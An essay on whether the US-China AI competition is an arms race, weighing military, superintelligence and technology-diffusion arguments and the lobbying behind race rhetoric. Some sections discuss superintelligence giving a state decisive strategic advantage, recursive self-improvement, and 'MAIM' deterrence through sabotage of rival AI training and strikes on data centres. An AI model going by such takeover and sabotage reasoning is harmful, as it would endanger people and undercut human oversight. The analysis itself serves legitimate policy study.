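# Is the AI race with China an arms race? The argument, and who holds the frontier chips, researchers and models

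## What an arms race is, and the argument about AI and China

An arms race is a competition in which two rival states build up military power abnormally fast, each mainly because of the other. The standard examples are the battleship programmes of Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union after the Second. Since the mid-2010s, officials, company heads and journalists have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), usually to competition between the United States and China. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, *AI arms race takes centre stage* (Ghobrial, 2026) described "an arms race towards global AI dominance".

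People who call the AI competition between the United States and China an arms race usually argue for a policy too. They reason that in an arms race, American companies and the American armed forces should build AI as fast as they can, and anyone who wants to slow down is in effect proposing to lose. Others agree that the countries compete but describe the competition differently. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), of the Hoover Institution, distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from a race between two superpowers. Which description fits depends partly on the facts and partly on what a few terms mean.

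### Four terms

Political scientists use "arms race" more narrowly than newspapers do. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) takes its definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under that definition, two or more nations must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, with "abnormally" defined numerically, and they must do so because of their military rivalry rather than domestic politics. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. So a state that replaces its old tanks with better ones is not necessarily in an arms race, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. An arms race is more like two families whose children want the same school place. Each family keeps adding hours of private tuition because the other does, and both may spend more money without improving either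 child's position relative to the other.

A technology race is a competition between firms or states to develop or adopt a technology first, for any purpose. The rush to produce a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020 was one. These races can still greatly affect national power. Scharre gives the example of the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. Military strength followed economic strength. On this account, a country could lose a great deal by falling behind in AI even without an arms race.

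A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* gives new weapons, forces on alert and new alliances as examples of such steps. Similarly, if a householder who fears burglars buys a large dog, a neighbour with small children may feel less safe and buy a dog too, though neither meant any harm. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the idea in 1978 to explain how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war, as Glaser recounts in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). An arms race can grow out of a security dilemma, but a state bent on conquest can also start an arms race on purpose, and a security dilemma can lead to a new alliance or a hasty weapons programme without any spiral in spending.

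A general-purpose technology is one that people use across the whole economy as well as in the armed forces. Electricity, for example, powers both kitchen refrigerators and radar stations. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) adds that such a technology keeps improving and makes innovation possible in the industries that apply it. Its examples include steam engines, semiconductors and the internet. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggested that a few such technologies drive whole eras of growth.

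### Where "AI arms race" came from

The phrase "AI arms race" reached a wide public through a warning about autonomous weapons, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented it at a conference in Buenos Aires in late July 2015. By then more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed it, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). The letter covered only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable", and they asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They also expected these weapons to be cheap and to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because unlike nuclear bombs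 they need no costly or rare materials.

American defence officials took up the phrase over the next few years. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. By 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the US Air Force, was warning of a "digital arms race with China". Scharre, who quotes both men, argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race and that "security dilemma" was the better name for the military competition.

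Governments now use the language of racing in formal policy. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opened by stating that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the passage Asia Times quoted, the plan then compared this race to the space race and promised economic as well as military rewards. Six months later, on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, signed an AI strategy for the armed forces. One of its instructions, on designing military computer systems so that parts can be swapped quickly, begins "In the AI arms race". Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead* also quotes Hegseth as saying that America's adversaries were "running a wartime arms race". *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh,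 2026) objects that the strategy treats the arms race as a settled condition without arguing for it.

The Chinese government pledged in a November 2025 white paper, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The same sentence also commits China to developing military AI in line with worldwide military trends and its own defence needs. The pledge is weak evidence in either direction, since a government in an arms race would also have reason to deny it. In June 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, repeated that AI should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

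Over those eleven years the phrase, which had referred to autonomous weapons, came to cover nearly everything in the AI industry, including chatbots and the data centres that run them. The 2015 signatories cited the danger of an arms race to argue for a ban, but many of the officials who speak of a race today use it to argue for moving faster.

### The argument in four steps

Few people set out the whole case for racing in one place. Put in order, it runs like this:

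1. Military technologies naturally produce arms races.
2. AI is a military technology.
3. China is a close enough rival to win.
4. So the United States must race, and slowing down means losing.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about the world, while step 4 is a recommendation that depends on a few further assumptions its supporters often leave unstated.

**Step 1** is a claim about history, and the important word is "naturally". The battleship and nuclear races show that a military technology can set off an arms race, but not that it usually does, because famous races are the cases people remember. A fair test would start from a list of military technologies, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how often rival states then built up at an abnormal rate because of each other. A high count would support the step, as would evidence that governments tried to hold back and could not.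 Cases in which rivals adopted a new weapon at an ordinary pace, or agreed to forgo it, would count against it. The 2015 letter cites some possible counterexamples, including the international agreements against chemical and biological weapons and the treaties that ban blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space.

**Step 2** has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, AI is a military technology because armed forces use it, which nobody disputes. Hegseth's strategy alone starts seven projects, including one for fighting with AI-enabled systems in swarms and one for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that help to plan campaigns and choose targets. But armed forces also use electricity, lorries and spreadsheets, and few people would expect an arms race over those. On the strong reading, AI is a military technology in the way that a missile is, so competition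 over AI is mainly competition over weapons. Scharre denies this and groups AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine.

The argument is valid only if "military technology" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2. Evidence for the strong reading would include a large military share of all AI spending, armed forces that decide what developers build, or wars decided by which side had the better AI. If private firms pay for most of the work and sell most of it to civilians, that favours the comparison with electricity, but it would not make the military uses harmless or unimportant.

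**Step 3** is that the two countries are close enough to be racing, which is also why Wallace's definition requires comparable capabilities. A very large American lead would weaken the case for racing, because the United States could pause and still be ahead. The case is strongest if China is level or just behind. The evidence that matters is therefore the size of the gap, whether it is growing or shrinking, and how long China would need to close it if the United States slowed down. A lead of a few months matters more when the technology is advancing quickly.

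The location of know-how therefore matters a great deal. Know-how is the practical ability to make something, including skills nobody has written down. It is spread unevenly across the steps in making a usable AI model.

The chain begins with chip design, where American companies lead, above all Nvidia, in California. Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the most advanced AI chips, that is usually TSMC, whose main factories are in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the finished processor sits beside stacks of very fast memory, most of which comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Cloud companies and AI developers then install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. There a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic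 trains a model. Over weeks or months, the chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. After testing, the developer deploys the model, which again runs on chips in a data centre, now answering requests from users who may be students or air force officers.

The White House describes America as the world leader in data-centre construction, computing hardware performance and models. Even if that is right, the hardware lead depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. A blockade or an earthquake that shut TSMC's factories in Taiwan would shrink it immediately, even if engineers in California were as skilled as before. American efforts to keep chip-making machines out of China also depend in part on the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports. One could count these friendly countries'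 strengths as part of the American side, and the action plan's opening passage speaks of a race that "the United States and its allies" must win. But then the competitor is a coalition, whose members have their own trade with China and their own views on how fast to go.

Know-how also spreads at different speeds. A rival that buys a foundry's machines still needs years of trial and error to learn how to make working chips with them. But it can download a finished model in an afternoon if the developer publishes the parameters. China could therefore be far behind at one link of the chain and close behind at another, so anyone who says "close enough to win" has to specify which link they mean and what would be won.

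Besides the first three steps, **Step 4** requires that whoever leads gains something large and lasting, that China would not slow down if the United States did, and that haste does less damage than delay. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent assumes the prize is very large. He said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). That is true only if the leader gets what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. The Pentagon made a more modest claim the same month, that a slower pace would let America's adversaries gain ground, according to Népszava's Hungarian news report *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026).

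A person can fear a Chinese lead in AI and still want to slow down. Over one weekend in September 2026, the heads of three leading American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, all called on AI companies to slow their most advanced work. At the same time, Amodei argued that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

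Evidence for step 4 would include signs that an early lead in AI tends to grow, for instance because AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, or signs that Beijing would use an American pause to overtake the United States. Evidence against it would include signs that followers catch up cheaply, or an agreement to slow down that each side could verify. According to Glaser's work on arms races, which Scharre summarises, either conclusion is possible, because a state sometimes does best to arm even though its rival will respond, and sometimes does better to hold back or negotiate.

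The same calculation should include the risks of haste. In his strategy for the Department of War, Hegseth tells the armed forces that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. Whether he is right depends on how often rushed systems fail and how badly. Scharre gives the older example of the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow pattern. In April 2000 that airflow pattern caused a V-22 to crash, killing 19 American service members.

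## The case that the United States and China are in a military race

The military case for racing has two versions, and some people hold only one of them. In the battlefield version, AI improves ordinary military power. It helps armed forces find targets, fly drones, break into enemy computers and decide faster than the enemy, so neither side can safely go without it. In the superintelligence version, the first state to build AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks gains a decisive strategic advantage, so a state that finishes even a few months behind could lose permanently.

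### AI on the battlefield

Suppose a drone spots a mobile missile launcher. An analyst confirms what it is, a commander approves a strike and an artillery unit fires. A launcher crew that needs twenty minutes to pack up and drive off will usually escape if this process takes an hour, but will usually die if software cuts it to five minutes. The crew's army must then move faster, hide better or speed up its own strikes, whatever its generals think of AI. Both armies might prefer that neither had the software, but neither can easily check what is running on the other's computers.

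The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress set up, made an early official case for this competition in 2021. Its vice chair said that the United States lacked the strategy, organisation and resources to win the competition with China for "effective implementation of AI", according to LexLeader's *Who Has AI Advantage in US vs. China?* The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* also stresses putting AI to use, and expects the fastest military to win. On that view, a country with the second-best models could beat the country with the best ones if its procurement were faster.

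Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Department of War is the most forceful official statement of the battlefield version of the argument. He wrote that "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", and he called the rate at which units learn and adopt new tools a decisive variable. He ordered the armed forces to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A new board can waive any internal rule that slows a project, unless the rule is written into law. One of his seven projects aims to turn intelligence about an enemy's technology into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates" when he described the team in charge of this work, in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

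Supporters can also point to China's military use of AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created, reported in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that China was developing AI for unmanned vehicles, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare", or attempts to shape what an enemy thinks. According to FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025), the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report described a Chinese military that relies increasingly on AI as it prepares for a possible attack on Taiwan. FDD is a Washington think tank that advocates a hard line on China, though here it was summarising a government document.

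The military version of the argument needs less speculation than the superintelligence version. The political scientist James Fearon rejects the superintelligence version but accepts much of the military one in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and says better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

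But the battlefield version also supports a weaker conclusion than many of its proponents draw. It gives the American armed forces a reason to adopt AI promptly, as they adopted radar and jet engines, but it gives AI companies much less reason to build ever more capable models as fast as they can, unless the newest model makes a large difference in combat. The race it describes also has no end, because each side can respond to the other's improvements. Fearon also guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground while better sensors watch them. If he is right, being somewhat behind would be less dangerous for a country that mainly wants to keep what it has.

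### The calls for a Manhattan Project

The idea that AI could decide the whole contest became prominent in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his essay "Situational Awareness" that superintelligence would bring a "decisive economic and military advantage", and that the United States had to get there before China. He compared a lead of a few years to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The same year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote about a coalition of democracies gaining "robust military superiority". Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes both men and treats these phrases as synonyms for "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014. Bostrom defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination".

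In November 2024 the USCC recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. It also recommended that Congress give the government authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense assign AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a manufacturer's queue. The commission reasoned that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages "will tip the balance of power in its favor".

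According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI for this purpose. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The commission has kept to its view of the stakes, writing in its 2025 report that whoever leads in AI and quantum technology "will control the encryption of the digital economy", according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

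In the second half of 2026, the best-known statements of the case were slogans. President Trump declared in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called in August for actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both men and opposes racing, but sets out the reasoning behind it more fully than either did. It explains that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation could help to build a better one, and superintelligence might follow quickly. Its owner might be able to find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. Either would mean that the enemy's nuclear weapons no longer protected it.

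### From self-improving AI to a beaten rival

This chain of events starts with AI rapidly improving itself. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines an "intelligence recursion" as "fully autonomous AI research and development". It quotes Sam Altman, who has talked of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month.

AI already does much of the engineering in AI development, so this process has begun. How fast it would go without humans is still conjecture. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster in the five years after AI overtook humans at most tasks. Progress could be slower, because new ideas may still have to wait for experiments and chips.

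The leader must then stay ahead. A small lead worries people because faster research would make it matter more. If automated research moved ten times faster than today's, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace.

However, a lead can also shrink when rivals copy or steal the leader's models. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, put the American lead over China in the best models at six to nine months. He said it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not practised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic wants tighter export controls and has a commercial interest in them, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that much of China's apparent progress rests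 on capabilities taken from American models. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so a company could prevent it by keeping its best system to itself. It would still have to guard against spies, because a trained model is a set of files that can be stolen, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax".

For these reasons some critics think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Their argument is strong for an ordinary lead of some months. It is weaker if self-improvement is very fast, because a model that took six months to steal would be obsolete by then, and nobody knows how fast the leader is moving. A thief also needs enough chips to run the stolen model.

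Next, the leader has to turn better AI into better weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences, new kinds of drones and "comprehensively destructive cyberweapons", and they think being able to keep inventing such things faster than anyone else would matter more than any one of them. Fearon replies that even if an AI works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, someone must still build the factories, settle thousands of small design choices and train troops to use the swarms, which would give a rival time to notice and respond. Cyberweapons are the main exception, since software needs no factory.

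Even a great advantage in weapons might not decide everything. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to achieve its political goals. It was also the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not dominate the Soviet Union. A believer in the superintelligence version could answer that early atomic bombs were few and had only one use, whereas superintelligence could help with almost everything.

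### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

Unlike those opponents, China has nuclear weapons. Fearon therefore concentrates on the end of the chain, where the leader disarms its rival. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. He argues that this makes North Korea quite secure against invasion, although its population is about 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny by comparison. A war between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, than a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome.

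To escape this situation, a state with superintelligence would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts it could get either. A first strike would have to find submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores of weapons, then destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. Fearon gives no figures, but if an attack depended on 1,000 separate steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that all of them would work is about 37 percent. An attacker could improve the odds with back-ups, but it could not be sure of its estimate of those odds, and a single mistake might lead to the destruction of several of its cities.

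The defender would also respond, and many of its options need no advanced AI. It could add decoys or choose its missile trucks' routes at random, so that no attacker, however intelligent, could predict them without more information. It could isolate its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and check orders against printed tables of random codes. If sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, it could keep missile submarines in a large lake, such as China's Lake Qinghai. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or overthrow the government.

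Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. A state that expected its missiles to be stopped could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel under them.

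He concludes that getting to AGI first would not allow the United States or China to conquer the other, or to coerce it much on matters it considers vital. But he allows that if one side could remove every intruder from its own military networks while shutting down the other's, its conventional forces would have a large advantage, at least for a time. His argument would fail altogether if an AI could control the minds of generals, though he thinks nuclear weapons would be far from the biggest problem in such a world.

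Rendall and colleagues are not persuaded. They suggest that people trying to predict whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them. A danger can be likely even if it is hard to picture. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives little support for racing. Fearon observes that if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. The sensible policy would then be to stop everyone, including oneself, from building it.

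On present evidence, Fearon's side of the argument about nuclear deterrence is stronger. States already use, or could soon start using, most of the countermeasures he lists, while a disarming strike depends on abilities that no AI has shown. His case is strongest if the defender has a year or two to adapt. A very fast jump in AI capability would shorten that time.

Leaders may also act on false beliefs. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that a government might attack because it fears that its rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is unrealistic.

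### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

That fear is central to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and chaired the 2021 commission, and Alexandr Wang is an AI entrepreneur. They accept the premise that led the USCC to recommend a race, which is that sole possession of superintelligence might give a state overwhelming power. But they conclude that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would backfire, because they expect rival governments to find out and sabotage it to avoid being dominated.

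They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, each power watches the other's most advanced AI projects and threatens to disable any that look like a bid for dominance. A government might begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a model, and if that failed, move to open cyberattacks and then to missiles or bombs. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that physical strikes could hit power supplies as well as data centres.

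Hendrycks and Khoja say the clearest trigger for such action would be an intelligence recursion, in which a large number of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They think the threat to act is realistic because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. They want governments to leave these sites exposed, discuss in advance what they would not tolerate and eventually let inspectors in. Both sides have a reason to negotiate if neither can safely rush to build superintelligence.

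Critics doubt that a government would carry out the threat, or that its rival would give in to it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation point out that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the state down by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and that the state would reveal its intentions by defying the threat. Their answer is reasonable, but in giving it they concede that the threat may not stop a determined government.

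David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too short for a rival to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections run from months to years. Both sides rely on forecasts of a speed that nobody knows, which is also why the first link in the chain is conjecture.

A physical attack, the last of these threats, is the hardest to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but China and the United States, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless from outside. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if it could see that an intelligence explosion had begun.

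Better protection could make that choice more likely. If both countries secured their AI projects well enough to defeat hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of a missile attack would remain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) regard that situation as dangerously unstable. Yet many of the defences a company needs to keep Chinese spies away from its models would also keep saboteurs out.

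## The case that it is a wider technology competition

People reject the phrase "arms race" for different reasons. Some say that AI is a general-purpose technology, so countries mainly compete to put it to use. Others say that nobody can win, because whatever the leader discovers soon reaches everyone else. A third group thinks the race is largely an American story, told by people who profit from it. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, China could be racing to build AI even if the technology is like electricity, and people who profit from describing a race could still be right that there is one.

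### A tool that countries adopt

"AI is not an arm," writes James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank. In the old naval races, counting battleships showed who was ahead. Dozens of private companies build AI software for profit, and Lewis thinks revenue and market share are the best measures of their performance. He adds that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

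Several academics had made the same point earlier. Michael Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine in 2018, much as Scharre later compared it to electricity. Heather Roff argued in 2019 that the arms-race frame misdescribes AI because AI is a broad set of techniques, not a weapon. Jeffrey Ding added a theory of how such technologies make countries powerful. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but in Ding's account the United States pulled ahead because it trained many more ordinary engineers, who spread machine tools through one industry after another. If AI works the same way, the country whose factories, hospitals and ministries learn to use it will gain most, whoever builds the best model.

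That learning is slow. A steelworks that buys access to a model must still connect it to the plant's records, retrain its staff and decide who checks the results. A country whose best models are six months behind another's could be ten years ahead or ten years behind in this kind of work.

The claim that AI is not a weapon at all has held up less well. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) called machine learning "a vast toolbox" and expected it only to improve existing weapons gradually for the foreseeable future. Russia and Ukraine now both use drones that can find and destroy a target without a human's explicit permission, so some AI systems are weapons, even though AI is plainly more than that.

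A better reply from those who favour racing is that general-purpose technologies have decided wars. In 1870 France's railways were about as good as Prussia's, but the Prussian general staff had planned in detail how to use trains, got its army to the frontier in better order and won. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest "wins". Senator Chuck Schumer has gone further, warning that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". In his view, losing would do so much harm because AI resembles electricity.

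The reply is right about the stakes, and comparing AI to electricity should not reassure anyone. But it does not by itself justify a sprint for the next model, which is the policy its proponents usually want. Neither France nor Prussia had invented the railway, and Prussia did not win by building the fastest locomotive. The lesson of 1870 is to train people, reform procurement and rehearse, which a country can do with models that already exist.

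### A race without a finish line

The White House's action plan compares the AI race to the space race, which America won by landing people on the Moon. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing. If the United States builds a remarkable system this year, China will build a similar one later, and both will keep building. Arbel and Tokson argue that a permanent win would require stopping China from ever catching up, by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research or by threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who talk about winning should say openly whether they mean this.

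People who see a wider technology competition mainly cite how fast discoveries spread. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Copying also happens without permission. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own models on the answers.

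A company's advance can help its rivals even if it keeps the method secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and disclosed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned that the approach worked and was worth investing in. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when a leader speeds up, its followers may speed up too. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also cites a measure on which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

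Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, reaches a similar view from studying China. In his annual letter for 2025, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he judged China to be behind in AI, "but not by years". He expected Chinese laboratories to follow closely if an American one built superintelligence, so any decisive strategic advantage would have to take effect immediately. He would rather the two countries tried to "win the AI future" than the AI race. For the United States, that means generating more electricity, reviving manufacturing and working out how companies and workers can use AI, as well as building good models.

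These arguments are good ones against the comparison with the Moon landing, but weaker against the idea of an arms race, because arms races have no finish line either. The naval race between Britain and Germany had no set end point, and Wallace's definition does not mention one. A temporary lead can still matter a great deal if a war starts while it lasts. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute article, points out that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. In the Cold War, coming second or even fourth seems to have mattered much less. So the value of being first depends partly on whether the two countries are already fighting for survival, which the United States and China are not.

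Some knowledge also spreads slowly. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody has written down. AI depends on chips from such factories, so a hawk can accept nearly everything Arbel and Tokson say about leaks and conclude that America should stop the leaks and guard the chips.

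The hardest case for the argument that the race has no finish line is AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns in technology usually diminish, that hardware and electricity would become the limits, and that a lasting advantage would need exponential growth. Exponential growth is not quite the right condition, though. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States with a delay of six months. If capability doubles every year, the American systems are always about 1.4 times as capable as the Chinese ones. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. Growth is exponential in both cases, and China is six months behind in both. The important questions are how fast capability grows and whether a 64-fold advantage is enough to do something irreversible within six months. So far, their description fits the evidence well, since leads in AI models have been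 short and rivals have kept closing them.

### Who tells the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to AGI while China pursues long-term development. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

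Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how technology executives warned Washington about Chinese competition. It cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman, who was seeking billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI had to match it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, at a hearing after a privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI and the software company Palantir, whose heads both warned Washington about China, won large defence contracts. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale AI's head, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington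 Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Opponents of regulation have also used this story. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website. The next year, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws also invoked the race with China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium, but it did not become law. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He shows that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all appealed to competition or national security when the White House asked for advice on its action plan in 2025. OpenAI's submission described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by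 2030" and complained about a patchwork of state rules.

But the companies do not agree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips so that China falls behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Officials in the second Trump administration were also divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which describes a fight for market share.

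A claim can also be true even if the people making it stand to gain from it. The people who study the lobbying have connections of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funded think tanks behind the chip controls when it was called Open Philanthropy. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. Still, the quotations and advertisements are on record, and they are convincing evidence that companies used the race to get things they already wanted.

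It is harder to show that the race is "almost entirely" an American invention, because Chinese leaders use similar language. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. Abiri thinks the same logic weakened Chinese regulation. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, though it kept strict rules on political content. In a September 2026 essay for a Chinese reading society, Zhou Li described an escalating "model race" and a shrinking gap with the United States (周 (2026), *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*).

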